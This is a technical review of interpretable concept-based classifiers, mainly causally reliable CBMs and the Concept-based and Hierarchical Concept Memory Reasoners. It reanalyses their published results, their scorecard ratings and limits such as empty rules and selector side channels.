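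*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) aims for reliability by using a graph from outside the neural network, supplied either by experts or by an automatic procedure. The procedure first runs a standard algorithm that infers links from the data and leaves a link undirected when the data don't determine its direction. It then queries a language model with access to relevant documents ten times about each undirected link, and uses the most common answer to either give the link a direction or delete it.

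De Felice and colleagues checked the graphs on synthetic datasets whose true causal graphs are known. The table shows the number of wrong links. The CBM column is based on the assumption that every concept points directly to the label.

| Dataset | True links | CBM | Data only | Data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
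| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The language model helped a great deal on Sachs and not at all on Hailfinder. Asia and Sachs are well-known public examples, so their graphs may have been in the language model's training data, and the results may overstate how well the method would work on a new scientific problem. Even so, the learned graphs are far closer to the true graphs than the CBM's arrangement is.

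Once it has a graph, the causally reliable CBM predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \text{causes of } i} \theta_{ij}(x)\, V_j.$$

A neural network sets the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ separately for each input, so the model is a universal classifier whatever the graph. For example, if a cause has the value 0.5 and the right answer is 0.9, a weight of 1.8 produces it. When De Felice and colleagues removed some of the concepts from Asia, the model was still 70.8% accurate, close to the 71.0% of an ordinary network, while the stochastic CBM fell to 61.8% and a linear CBM to 56.0%. But this freedom weakens the explanation, because a person can check the sum, as in the LICEM model for text, but can't see why the network produced a weight of 1.8. The graph may match the world even when the weights do not, and De Felice and colleagues don't claim to have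 found the true equations.

An experiment on telling odd digits from even ones shows the difference between transparency and reliability. In the training set all the odd digits were green, but in the test set all the even ones were. A transparent model could display an arrow from "green" to "odd", and a user would correctly learn that the model relies on colour. The automatic procedure also found this link in the data, but the language model rejected it. The encoder still learned the false pattern, so every model failed at first on the test set. After a user corrected the digit, the causally reliable model reached about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The better graph made corrections more useful, though it didn't fix the encoder.

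### A correction is evidence

Both graph models pass a correction only along the arrows, from causes to effects, which wastes information. Suppose a graph contains the arrow "smoking → lung cancer", and a doctor changes "lung cancer" from absent to present. This new fact about the patient should make smoking seem more likely. A do-intervention would leave "smoking" unchanged, because it treats the cancer as something the doctor caused. Stochastic and latent class models update in both directions, which suits someone who is correcting a mistake.

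De Felice and colleagues argue that stochastic CBMs also spread corrections along spurious correlations. This is a fair concern if those correlations don't hold in new data, but they help when the new data resembles the training data. De Felice and colleagues report that their own model gains more from fewer corrections than the stochastic CBM does. However, they always corrected causes before effects, which favours a model that passes corrections in that direction.

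A more recent comparison suggests that the causal graph matters little on familiar data. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, start from a known causal graph and calculate exactly how forcing one concept changes the others in the population as a whole. Doing the same for a particular photograph is much harder, because it depends on how the photograph itself came about, including causes that are not among the concepts. Chen and Zhao therefore blend the encoder's prediction for the photograph with the graph's prediction for the population:

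$$q(c) \propto p_{\text{photo}}(c)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{graph}}(c)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a user corrects "black wings". The encoder still gives "black back" a probability of 0.2, but the graph gives it 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the blend is 0.6, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it is about 0.86.

On ordinary test data, this model was the most accurate on MNIST-Addition, but on three other datasets all the models, including the stochastic and causally reliable CBMs, were about equally accurate. When Chen and Zhao turned the test images upside down, the encoder's accuracy on digits fell from over 92% to below 20%. With $\alpha$ set to 0.9, their model then beat the next best by 23 percentage points on MNIST-Addition after one correction, and by 24 points on CelebA after two. Much of this gain may come from relying little on an encoder that no longer works. On the rotated images, accuracy kept rising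 as $\alpha$ rose to 1, where the model relies on the image only for the corrected concepts. None of the competing models could reduce its reliance on the encoder in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how much the causal directions contributed.

### Ratings on the four criteria

Debot and colleagues rated only the original stochastic CBM and the causal concept graph model. The evidence above supports the following ratings, which differ from theirs in two places.

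| Model | Universal classifier | Interpretable predictions | Expressive concept interventions | Model interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic CBM | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Latent class CBM | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Residual stochastic CBM | yes | partly, but 20 inputs have no names | yes | partly |
| Causal concept graph model | yes | no | yes, but only from cause to effect | partly |
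| Causally reliable CBM | yes | partly | yes, but only from cause to effect | partly |

Debot and colleagues rate the stochastic CBM "partly" for expressive interventions and the graph model "yes". But the stochastic CBM deserves at least as high a mark, because correcting one of its concepts changes every correlated concept, while a correction in the graph model never changes the causes of the corrected concept.

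Their "no" for editing the stochastic CBM also seems too strict. The model has the same linear task predictor as a CBM, so a person can edit its weights in the same way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest that users could also edit the covariance matrix, but they haven't tested this. It would be awkward, because the entries constrain one another. If "black wings" and "black tail" each have a correlation of 0.9 with "black back", their correlation with each other can't be lower than 0.62. An editor who wanted to set it to zero would have to change other entries too. They would also have to use the version with a single matrix for the whole dataset, since the per-photograph version produces a new matrix for each photograph.

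In a graph model, a person can delete an arrow or supply a whole graph before training. Dominici and colleagues supplied graphs from a separate algorithm, and accuracy hardly changed. But nobody can edit what an arrow does, because that depends on a neural network or on weights that change with every input. The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner addresses this by linking concepts with readable rules.

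## The Concept-based Memory Reasoner, which selects learned rules

Researchers used readable rules to predict the label from the concepts before anyone used them to link concepts to one another. A logic rule can combine concepts in ways that a linear layer can't, and people can still read it. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner, which generates a new rule for every input. Its successor, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner, selects from a fixed list of learned rules instead.

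### A new rule for every photograph

The Deep Concept Reasoner starts with a score and a vector for each concept, as a CEM does. For each species, two small networks take each concept's vector as input. One outputs the concept's role, which is 1 if the rule should require the concept and 0 if it should require its absence. The other outputs the concept's relevance $\psi_j$, which is 0 if the rule should leave the concept out. The model then evaluates the resulting rule on the concept scores alone.

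Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, the model uses fuzzy logic, in which "not $a$" is $1 - a$, "$a$ and $b$" is the smaller of the two scores, and "$a$ or $b$" is the larger. If $\ell_j$ is the score of concept $j$, or 1 minus the score when the role is 0, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \min_j \max(1 - \psi_j,\; \ell_j).$$

Suppose the networks produce the rule "crow if black wings and no white belly", in which "hooked beak" is irrelevant. If the scores are 0.9 for black wings and 0.2 for a white belly, the score for "crow" is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

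Each prediction comes with a short rule, which can help explain errors. When Barbiero and colleagues examined an apparent mistake on the XOR task, they found that the rule was correct and the dataset had the wrong label. The model also reached 97.4% on MNIST-Addition without any digit labels, close to the 97.2% to 98.0% reached by four systems that were given the rules of addition.

The rules for individual photographs may not show how the model behaves in general. The vectors can hold any information about the photograph, so the networks could write "crow if black wings" for every crow and "crow if no black wings" for every raven. Each prediction would be correct and each rule readable, but nobody could learn from the rules how the model tells the two birds apart. Barbiero and colleagues suggest collecting the rules from all the training examples and joining them with "or", which here would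 give "crow if black wings or no black wings", a condition that is always true. They acknowledge that such a summary only approximates the model's behaviour. A new photograph can also produce a rule that never appeared in training. De Santis and colleagues point out that nobody can therefore check all the rules before using the model or insert one of their own.

### From photograph to selected rule

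*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by making the list of rules finite. The Memory Reasoner treats each species as a separate yes-or-no question and learns a rulebook for it. In the experiments, the maximum size of a rulebook was between 3 and 20 rules. A rule gives every concept one of three roles: positive if the concept must be present, negative if it must be absent, and irrelevant if it doesn't matter. The answer is "yes" if all the conditions hold.

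To make a prediction, the concept encoder gives each concept a probability, as in a CBM. The selector, which usually reads the same photograph, gives each rule a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The model then evaluates every rule on the concepts and averages the results:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sum_s p(s \mid x) \prod_j v_{sj}.$$

Here $p(s \mid x)$ is the weight of rule $s$. The factor $v_{sj}$ is the probability of concept $j$ if the concept has a positive role in rule $s$, 1 minus that probability if the role is negative, and 1 if the concept is irrelevant.

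Suppose the encoder gives "black wings" a probability of 0.9, "white belly" 0.1 and "hooked beak" 0.3, and the rulebook for crows has two rules. The rule "black wings and no white belly" gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "black wings and hooked beak" gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the selector gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of "crow" is

$$0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.2 \times 0.27 = 0.702.$$

If a user marks the white belly as present, the first rule drops to 0 and the probability of "crow" falls to 0.054. The selector's weights stay the same because the photograph hasn't changed. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues first round the concept probabilities to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage. With rounding, the first rule would give 1 and the second 0 before the user's correction, so the probability of "crow" would be 0.8.

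The model has to learn both the rules and when to use them. Each concept can have one of three roles in a rule, so twelve concepts allow $3^{12}$, or 531,441, different rules, and trying them all soon becomes impractical as the number of concepts grows. The model therefore stores each rule as a learned vector, which a network decodes into probabilities for the three roles of each concept. Training can adjust these probabilities gradually. Afterwards, the model keeps only the most likely role of each concept, which leaves a fixed rule that a person can read.

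### Three rules that fit any label

The Memory Reasoner is a universal classifier if it has at least three rules for each label. In the proof by Debot and colleagues, the first rule treats every concept as irrelevant, so it is always true. The second requires every concept to be present, and the third requires every concept to be absent.

For a photograph of a crow, the selector picks the rule that always outputs "yes". For any other bird, it needs a rule that fails. If the encoder has marked at least one concept as absent, the selector can pick the rule that requires every concept to be present. If the encoder has marked every concept as present, it can pick the rule that requires every concept to be absent. A large enough selector can compute both the species and the encoder's predictions from the photograph, so it can pick a rule that gives the right answer whatever the concepts are.

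But these rules explain nothing, since the selector has in effect chosen the label and then found a rule to produce it. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that with these three rules the selector becomes "a proxy for y", and that the model is only as interpretable as the rules it learns.

The problem also occurred in practice when Debot and colleagues trained the model on CelebA with a single concept, "five o'clock shadow". Its rulebook for "male" contained the three rules from the proof: predict "male" always, predict it if there is a shadow, and predict it if there is no shadow. They accept that these rules aren't meaningful, but a single concept leaves little room for better ones.

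### Making rules resemble their examples

To get more informative rules, Debot and colleagues add a regulariser, a training term that rewards a rule for resembling the examples that the selector assigns to it. They base this on the theory from cognitive science that people think of categories in terms of typical members. For each example whose label is "yes", training multiplies the likelihood under the selected rule by

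$$\prod_j \big(0.5\, p_j^{\text{irrelevant}} + p_j^{\text{positive}} [c_j = 1] + p_j^{\text{negative}} [c_j = 0]\big),$$

where the $p_j$ are the probabilities of concept $j$'s three roles and a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

The regulariser favours rules that include only what their examples have in common. If all the crows assigned to a rule have black wings, a positive role for "black wings" scores 1 on each bird, an irrelevant role 0.5 and a negative role 0. Without the regulariser, the positive and irrelevant roles would do equally well, because both let the rule answer "yes" for these birds. If the rule instead covers two crows and only one has the label "hooked beak", a positive or negative role for this concept scores 1 on one bird and 0 on the other, so the product is 0. An irrelevant role scores 0.5 on each, so the product is 0.25 and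 the concept drops out of the rule.

Another weight, $\beta$, sets the importance of label accuracy relative to this resemblance. Debot and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 30, depending on the dataset, and chose $\beta$ and the size of the rulebook partly by looking at the learned rules. The published rules may therefore look tidier than those a new user would first get.

The regulariser does not apply to examples labelled "no", so the selector can choose any rule that fails on them, and training does not favour a sensible one. When Debot and colleagues gave the model twelve concepts on CelebA, the rulebook for each label included a rule that required all twelve, among them "bald", "bangs" and "blond hair". No real face fits that description, so the selector can produce a "no" for any face by choosing this rule. Debot and colleagues leave explanations of negative predictions to future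 work.

A rule can also resemble an example without giving a reason for its label. In the published rulebook for restaurant reviews, one rule for "negative" applies when the food is bad, the ambience is not bad, the service is not good and the review doesn't mention noise. A rule for "positive" applies under the same conditions, except that ambience doesn't matter. When a review fits both rules, the selector determines its label. A user could therefore be told that a review is positive because the food was bad and the service wasn't good, which doesn't explain the label even though the rule may well resemble a few positive reviews in the training data.

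### Accuracy with complete and incomplete concepts

Debot and colleagues compared the Memory Reasoner with several other models, all using hard concepts. For every dataset except CUB, the table gives subset accuracy, which counts an example as correct only if all its labels are correct. For CUB, where the task covers only the first ten species, it gives the area under the ROC curve. This measures how well a model ranks examples, and guessing scores 50.

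| Dataset and labels | CBM, linear | CBM, neural | CEM | Deep Concept Reasoner | Memory Reasoner | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition, sum | 0.00 | 97.41 | 92.44 | 90.70 | 97.25 | 83.26 |
| The same, no concepts for 0 and 1 | 0.00 | 72.51 | 92.94 | 92.24 | 94.65 | 83.26 |
| Coloured digits, odd or even | 99.07 | 99.42 | 99.32 | 98.99 | 99.12 | 99.19 |
| CelebA, black hair, wavy hair and male | 49.02 | 50.29 | 65.44 | 35.65 | 63.17 | 65.33 |
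| CEBaB, positive or negative review | 45.15 | 83.70 | 83.30 | 67.30 | 85.14 | 88.67 |
| CUB, ten species (ROC area) | 50.60 | 55.83 | 57.03 | 50.00 | 60.07 | 64.07 |

The linear CBM's zeros come from the XOR problem. "The sum is 3" is true for the digit pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2) but false for (0, 2) and (1, 3), and no linear rule can fit all four cases. The Memory Reasoner handles them by storing a separate rule for each pair of digits.

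On the full version of MNIST-Addition, the selector received only the predicted digits, not the images. The 97.25% accuracy therefore shows that the model can learn good rules from complete concepts, but it doesn't show whether the selector can supply missing information. The standard network is a poor baseline on this task because its accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard error of 8.71 points.

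The version without concepts for 0 and 1 does test the selector, which received a representation of the images. Here the Memory Reasoner reached 94.65%, compared with 72.51% for the CBM with a neural task predictor. One of its rules for the sum 4 requires a single 3 and no other known digit. This fits the pair 1 and 3, but also 0 and 3, because the concepts can't distinguish 0 from 1. The selector has to recognise the 0 or 1 from the image, then choose this rule for the first pair and a rule that isn't satisfied for the second. The rule itself doesn't contain the information that decides whether the sum is 3 or 4.

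The same thing presumably happens on CelebA, where the Memory Reasoner scored 63.17%, close to the standard network's 65.33% and well ahead of the neural CBM's 50.29%. When Debot and colleagues reduced the number of concepts from 37 to 1, the Memory Reasoner and the CEM stayed accurate, while the CBMs became much less accurate. With one concept, the Memory Reasoner stayed accurate by using the three empty rules from the proof, so high accuracy on a small concept set is weak evidence that the explanations are good.

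The CUB result is weak for every model. A CBM with an ensemble of decision trees as its task predictor scored 62.97, higher than the Memory Reasoner. In 2026 De Santis and colleagues tested both rule-based models again, allowing the Memory Reasoner up to five rules. Both did well on CUB and AwA2 when the concept sets were incomplete. But their error rates approached 100% on CUB with all 112 concepts and on CIFAR-10 with more than 100 automatically labelled concepts.

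De Santis and colleagues blame the long rules, since one wrong concept makes the whole rule false. If each concept is wrong 3.4% of the time, as in Koh and colleagues' CBMs, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting 112 conditions right is $0.966^{112}$, or about 2%. The regulariser can make this worse. In Koh and colleagues' version of CUB, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so each concept scores higher as a condition than as irrelevant, and the rule tends to include all 112. A linear layer is less affected because a single wrong concept only shifts the total.

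### Finding known rules and adding new ones

For some tasks the true rules are known. On MNIST-Addition there is one rule for each pair of digits that produces a given sum, and the Memory Reasoner found all of them in every run. On the coloured digits it learned that colour is irrelevant to whether a digit is odd or even. These results are good evidence that training can find the right rules when the concepts are complete and easy to predict.

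Debot and colleagues then made the task harder by allowing only nine rules per sum. The sum 9 needs ten, so the model had to cover several pairs with one rule. It also merged pairs for other sums. One rule for the sum 8 allowed a 3 or a 4 in the first image and a 4 or a 5 in the second. This covers 3 + 5 and 4 + 4, but also 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, which don't add up to 8, so the selector had to avoid using the rule for those two. Partway through training, the researchers added a rule for 3 + 5. The selector learned to use it, and the old rule narrowed to 4 + 4. The learned rules converged to the true ones in every run.

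The result is encouraging, but an automatic procedure, rather than experts, compared the learned rules with the known answers and added every missing rule except one. Someone working with bird photographs has no known answers to compare against and might add rules that are only roughly right.

In another experiment, Debot and colleagues took rules for restaurant reviews from a decision tree and put them into the Memory Reasoner. The model was more accurate than the tree, even when it could learn no rules of its own. The gain came from the selector, which takes the review as input and chooses among the rules. So even a person who writes all the rules doesn't fully determine the predictions.

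This matters for removing bias, one of the uses that Debot and colleagues propose. They suggest that a user could ensure counterfactual fairness by making a sensitive concept, such as sex, irrelevant in every rule. Counterfactual fairness here means that a person's prediction would stay the same if their sex were different. But the selector can still detect a person's sex in a photograph and choose a stricter rule for women, so the edit alone can't guarantee fairness.

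### Proving properties before use

A finite rulebook also makes formal verification possible, which means proving that the model's answers satisfy some condition for every possible input. Let $c_1$ stand for "black wings", $c_2$ for "white belly" and $y$ for "crow". Suppose one rule requires $c_1$ and the other requires $c_1$ and not $c_2$, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ record which rule the selector chose. In logical notation, the model is

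$$(s_1 \oplus s_2) \land \big(y \Leftrightarrow (s_1 \land c_1) \lor (s_2 \land c_1 \land \lnot c_2)\big),$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two is true.

We can prove that $y$ implies $c_1$ by checking both rules the selector could choose. Under the first rule, $y$ is true exactly when $c_1$ is. Under the second, $y$ is true exactly when $c_1$ is true and $c_2$ is false. In both cases $y$ implies $c_1$, so the model can never predict "crow" for a bird without predicted black wings. It can still predict "crow" for a bird with both predicted black wings and a predicted white belly if the selector chooses the first rule. An ornithologist who wanted to prevent this could add "no white belly" to that rule.

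The guarantee also holds when the model averages over rules. For the average to exceed 0.5, at least one rule must give more than 0.5. That rule's value is a product of probabilities, which can't be larger than any of its factors. So if the model gives "crow" more than 0.5, it must also give "black wings" more than 0.5.

Debot and colleagues verified that no rule on MNIST-Addition requires two different digits in the same image. They also report that the twelve-concept rulebook for CelebA never gives a bald person wavy hair, because every rule for wavy hair requires "not bald" except one, which requires all twelve concepts. This second proof assumes that the encoder never predicts all twelve at once, which is likely but not guaranteed by the rulebook.

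The same reasoning reveals a mistake in that rulebook. Every rule for "male" also requires "not bald", again apart from the one that requires all twelve concepts, so under the same assumption the model can never classify anyone it considers bald as male. This is presumably because few faces in CelebA are bald, so the rules describe typical men with hair. The error could easily go unnoticed in an accuracy figure, but anyone who reads the three rules can spot it and delete the condition.

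Some rulebooks make useful guarantees impossible. If a rule for "positive review" has no conditions, the selector can choose it for any combination of concepts, so no statement of the form "a positive review implies good food" can be proved. The published rulebook for restaurant reviews has such a rule for both labels. Universality therefore conflicts with verification, because a rule that allows a label for every input puts no restriction on when the model can predict it.

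A successful proof covers only the step from predicted concepts to label. If a shadow makes a gull's wings look black, the encoder may predict "black wings", and the model can call the gull a crow without breaking the proven condition. A proof also doesn't show that the selector chooses well. For a bird with black wings and a white belly, the two rules in the example give opposite answers that are both consistent with the proof, and the selector determines which one the user gets.

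### How the model does on the four criteria

The Memory Reasoner has been proven to be a universal classifier, and the CelebA experiment supports this. In their 2025 scorecard, Debot and colleagues rightly gave it a "partly" for interpretable predictions. A person can read every rule and follow the selected one step by step, which isn't possible with a CEM, but the encoder and selector are still opaque. Trained models vary in how much they depend on the selector, which Debot and Marra have since measured.

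The Memory Reasoner gets another "partly" on the scorecard for model interventions, the same mark as the CBM, but it arguably deserves a higher one because a person can change a whole condition and prove what the change guarantees. Edits that restrict the model are the most dependable. For example, adding "no red shoulder patch" to every rule for crows ensures that the model never classifies a bird as a crow when it predicts a red patch. Adding a new rule is less certain, because the selector needs more training before it can use the rule and may still not select it.

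Debot and colleagues tested concept interventions only on MNIST-Addition, where correcting the digits raised the Memory Reasoner's accuracy from 97.25% to 100% and the CEM's from 92.44% to 94.68%. The selector in this test took the predicted digits as input, so a correction could presumably change which rule it selected. When the selector takes the photograph as input, a user can correct every concept and still get the wrong label because the selector picked the wrong rule.

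The interventions are not expressive, because the encoder predicts each concept separately, as in a CBM. The model's hierarchical successor adds rules between concepts, so correcting one concept can change the predictions for others.

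## The Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, which also predicts concepts by rules

In the Memory Reasoner, a user can read the rule that predicts "crow" from "black wings", but a neural network predicts "black wings" directly. In 2025, Debot and colleagues extended the rules to concepts with the Hierarchical Concept Memory Reasoner, the model with full marks on the published scorecard. It can learn "black back if black wings" as well as "crow if black back". It can also treat the label as another concept, so it predicts concepts and labels by the same procedure.

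### Source concepts and derived concepts

Every concept has its own list of rules (five or ten in the experiments), in the same format as the Memory Reasoner's. If "black wings" appears in any rule for "black back", it is a parent of "black back", so the rules define a graph. A concept whose rules are all empty has no parents and is a source concept. A neural network predicts source concepts directly from the photograph, as in a CBM. The network also computes a "present" and an "absent" vector for every concept, as in a CEM.

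For every other concept, a selector weighs up the concept's rules. It receives the predicted value of each parent, together with whichever of the parent's two vectors matches that value. If $w_k$ is the weight of rule $k$ and $\ell_k$ is 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it fails, then

$$p(c_i = 1) = \sum_k w_k\, \ell_k.$$

The model rounds this probability to 0 or 1 before using the concept in further rules. To evaluate a rule that gives concept $j$ the role $r_j$, it computes

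$$\ell = \prod_j \big([r_j = \text{irrelevant}] + [r_j = \text{positive}]\,[c_j = 1] + [r_j = \text{negative}]\,[c_j = 0]\big),$$

where the square brackets again stand for 1 (true) or 0 (false). The equation printed in the 2025 paper omits the first term. That must be a slip, because an ignored concept would then contribute a factor of zero, and every rule ignores at least the concept it predicts. No rule could ever hold. The corresponding formula that Debot and colleagues published in 2024 includes the term.

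### An ordering that prevents cycles

If the model learned both "black back if black wings" and "black wings if black back", each prediction would need the other first. To prevent this, the model gives each concept $i$ a learned priority $O_i$, and concept $j$ may appear in the rules for concept $i$ only if $O_j > O_i$. Otherwise its role is "irrelevant". The priority falls with every step from parent to child, so no path can return to its starting point. (The paper's prose reverses this order, which would work equally well.) Loops can't occur at any stage in this model, whereas the causal concept graph model uses a penalty to remove them during training.

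One of the paper's two theorems states that the model can represent every acyclic graph and no other kind. One can build a given graph by listing the concepts so that each comes after its parents, assigning falling priorities down the list, and giving each concept rules that require all its parents. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a sensible graph. Debot and colleagues stress that the arrows describe the model's reasoning, not causes in the world.

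Training fits the networks, rules and priorities together, and it evaluates each rule on the true labels of the parent concepts. At inference, the model evaluates the rules on predicted parents instead, so a mistake in a source concept can spread to everything derived from it. The compute needed for training grows with the square of the number of concepts. On CUB, each of the 112 concepts has five rules, and each rule assigns a role to each of the 112 concepts, which makes about 63,000 roles.

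### One correction through two levels

Suppose "black wings" and "white belly" are source concepts. "Black back" has two rules, "black wings and no white belly" and "white belly". "Crow" also has two, "black back and no white belly" and "black back and white belly". In a photograph of a crow with glare on its wings, the encoder marks both source concepts as absent. Both rules for "black back" fail, so both rules for "crow" fail too.

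A user now marks the wings as black, so the first rule for "black back" holds. The selector also receives the new value and the "present" vector for black wings. Suppose this raises the rule's weight from 0.3 to 0.9. The probability of a black back is then 0.9, which the model rounds to 1. If the weight had stayed at 0.3, the model would still have counted the back as not black.

The same two changes happen one level down. The rule "black back and no white belly" now holds, and the selector for "crow" has a new input. If the selector raises that rule's weight from 0.4 to 0.8, the probability of "crow" goes from 0 to 0.8.

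One of the published rules for MNIST-Addition concludes that a digit is 0 if it is not 1, not 2 and so on. If the encoder misses a 7 and marks all the other digits as absent, this rule holds and the model can predict 0 instead. Marking the 7 as present makes the rule fail, so one correction can fix both the missed 7 and the false 0.

Corrections pass only from parent to child concepts, as in the earlier graph models. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* that in any model that links concepts, correcting one concept may wrongly change others.

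### Two rules are enough for any answer

The other theorem is that the model is a universal classifier if every concept and label has at least two rules. This holds for source concepts because an ordinary neural network predicts them. For any other concept or label $y$, Debot and colleagues pick one parent, $c_1$, and use the rules "$y$ if $c_1$" and "$y$ if not $c_1$". Exactly one of these holds for any photograph, so the selector can produce "yes" by picking that rule or "no" by picking the other.

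The proof is sound, provided that the vectors carry enough information about the photograph. The selector knows the value of $c_1$, so it always knows which rule will hold. (The same pair would also work for the Memory Reasoner, whose 2024 proof used three rules.) If $w$ is the weight of the rule that holds, then

$$p(y = 1) = w \times 1 + (1 - w) \times 0 = w,$$

so the prediction is simply the selector's weight. As with the Deep Concept Reasoner, a user could follow every rule without learning how the model tells crows from ravens.

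In the Memory Reasoner, only the label could have such empty rules, but here every derived concept could. This is another reason to change the scorecard's "yes" for interpretable predictions to "partly". Debot and Marra left for future work the question of how much concept predictions rely on a side channel.

The Memory Reasoner's regulariser discourages empty rules during training. In these experiments, it multiplies a rule's training score on positive examples by $0.5^{0.1}$, or about 0.93, for each concept the rule ignores, so training favours longer, more specific rules.

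The published rules for MNIST-Addition, such as one that gives a sum of 7 for the digits 5 and 2, are correct in general, but some of those for CUB and CIFAR-10 are not. One CUB rule is "black throat if no yellow throat". Debot and colleagues take this to mean that the two colours exclude each other, but the rule also gives every white-throated bird a black throat. The model gets such a bird right only if the selector selects a different rule whose condition the bird does not meet. The CIFAR-10 rule "hooves if long neck" fits a horse but not an ostrich. Debot and colleagues accept that rules may be unreliable when the concepts are incomplete, since only the selected rule has to give the right answer. That is enough for accurate predictions, but a user who reads the throat rule as a general fact about birds will be misled.

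### Editing the graph and the rules

The reasoner's clearest strength is its support for model interventions. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if concept $j$ may appear in the rules for concept $i$, and 0 otherwise. The priorities normally determine these values, but a person can override them during training.

| Edit | What the person sets |
|---|---|
| Make concept $i$ a source, with no parents | $A_{ij} = 0$ for every $j$ |
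| Make concept $i$ a sink, with no children | $A_{ji} = 0$ for every $j$ |
| Forbid concept $j$ as a parent of concept $i$ | $A_{ij} = 0$ |
| Put the concepts in a chosen order | the priorities |
| Require, exclude or ignore a concept in one rule | the probability of that role, to 1 |
| Write a whole rule | the role of every concept in it |

Removing a permission can't create a cycle, so the first three edits are always safe. Adding a condition to a rule works only if the priorities allow it, so the person may have to change those too.

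Making the label a sink is important for explanations. If the label could be a parent, the model could predict "crow" directly from the photograph and then apply the rule "black wings if crow". This would be very accurate on CUB, because Koh and colleagues' cleaning gave every bird of a species the same attributes, but the attributes would not explain the species prediction. A sink may still have no parents, in which case a neural network predicts it directly, so a careful user would also require at least one concept in the label's rules.

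Forbidding a parent removes its value and its vectors from the selector's input, but the vectors of the other parents may still carry the same information, as in the causal concept graph model. Formal verification has the same limit as in the Memory Reasoner, though it also covers statements about concepts, such as "a bird with black wings never has white wings".

### Concept accuracy and corrections

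Debot and colleagues compared the model with a stochastic CBM, a causal concept graph model and an ordinary neural network that predicts each concept separately. Their charts don't include exact values, so the table gives rough ranges based on the charts' scales, which cover all four models. The last column describes corrections that start with the source concepts.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy before corrections | Change in accuracy on uncorrected concepts |
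|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic digits | 7 | 60–65% | up to 40 points |
| MNIST-Addition | 39 | about 98% | between −1 and 0 points |
| CUB | 112 | 80–90% | up to 20 points |
| CIFAR-10 | more than 100 | 85–90% | up to 10 points |

Before corrections, the hierarchical model was about as accurate as the others, so predicting concepts by rules reduced accuracy little. Its accuracy on MNIST-Addition is less impressive than it looks, because a model that marked every concept as absent would score 36/39, or 92%. The concepts are ten possible values for each of the two digits and 19 possible sums, and only three of these 39 are true for any pair of images.

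After corrections, the hierarchical model improved far more than the neural network and as much as or more than the other two models. The synthetic dataset strongly favors models that use a correction to one concept to update others. Its first concept is true 70% of the time when the first image shows a 1, and never when it shows a 0. The second concept depends on the second image in the same way. These random outcomes can't be determined from the images, so every model has to guess. The other five concepts are slightly noisy XORs of earlier ones, so once a user has supplied the first two, each of the rest can be predicted in turn with at least 95% accuracy.

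The order of corrections also favoured the hierarchical model, because it followed the graph that this model had learned. Debot and colleagues gave the causal concept graph model the same graph to make that comparison fair, but the stochastic CBM has no graph and gains nothing special from starting with the sources. (One passage in the paper describes the reverse order. This is presumably an error, since every descendant of a concept would then already be correct and no correction could spread.)

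They also tried two other orders of correction. When users started with the most uncertain concepts, the hierarchical model did best on every dataset except the synthetic one. When users corrected concepts at random, it performed about as well as the stochastic CBM on MNIST-Addition and CIFAR-10 but worse on CUB. Its advantage over predicting concepts separately is therefore more dependable than its advantage over the stochastic CBM, which depends on the order of corrections.

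### Few concepts and few labels

Debot and colleagues tested task accuracy on MNIST-Addition with 2, 8, 16 or 20 digit concepts, and made the sums sinks. The hierarchical model stayed accurate even with the smallest sets. Two yes-or-no concepts can't distinguish 19 sums, so in that case most of the information must come from the selector, and the rules are probably close to the empty pair in the proof. Debot and colleagues don't show this experiment's rules, which would have been a good test of the model's readability.

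The low-data experiment used supplied rules that defined 18 concepts in terms of 10 source concepts. (That makes 28 concepts, not the 39 used elsewhere, so it isn't clear which ones the rules covered.) The training set apparently contained only between 1% and 10% of the concept labels. With these rules, the derived concepts are right whenever the source concepts are. The rules also help when an example has a label only for a derived concept, because training can work backwards to the source concepts. For instance, if the sum is labelled 18, both digits must be 9.

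The chart of the results runs from about 94% to 98%, so the supplied rules added at most a few percentage points, although a rise from 94% to 98% would remove two-thirds of the errors. The experiment is good evidence that correct background knowledge can replace some labels. But the rules of addition have no exceptions, so it doesn't show how well the model performs with rules that are only usually true, as an ornithologist's would be.

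### What the source concepts mean

The source concepts remain as opaque as those of a CBM. If the encoder has learned to predict "black wings" from a background of bare trees, the mistake affects every rule that uses the concept.

Colamonaco and colleagues propose a remedy for this weakness in concept-based models generally. Their model compares parts of an image with a set of learned example patches, each with its own list of concepts that a person can check and correct. On coloured digits with deliberately wrong training labels, such corrections raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%. On faces, the patches reduced concept accuracy to 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for a CBM. The model has no rules between concepts, but such patches could in principle supply the source concepts for a model that has them.

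Debot and colleagues also did not test their model with users. The corrections in their experiments came from the datasets' labels, and the supplied rules came from arithmetic. A person checking the whole model on CUB would have to read 560 rules, some of them long, and remember that the selector may use any of them. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, which introduces a different hierarchical design based on the CEM, does include a user study.

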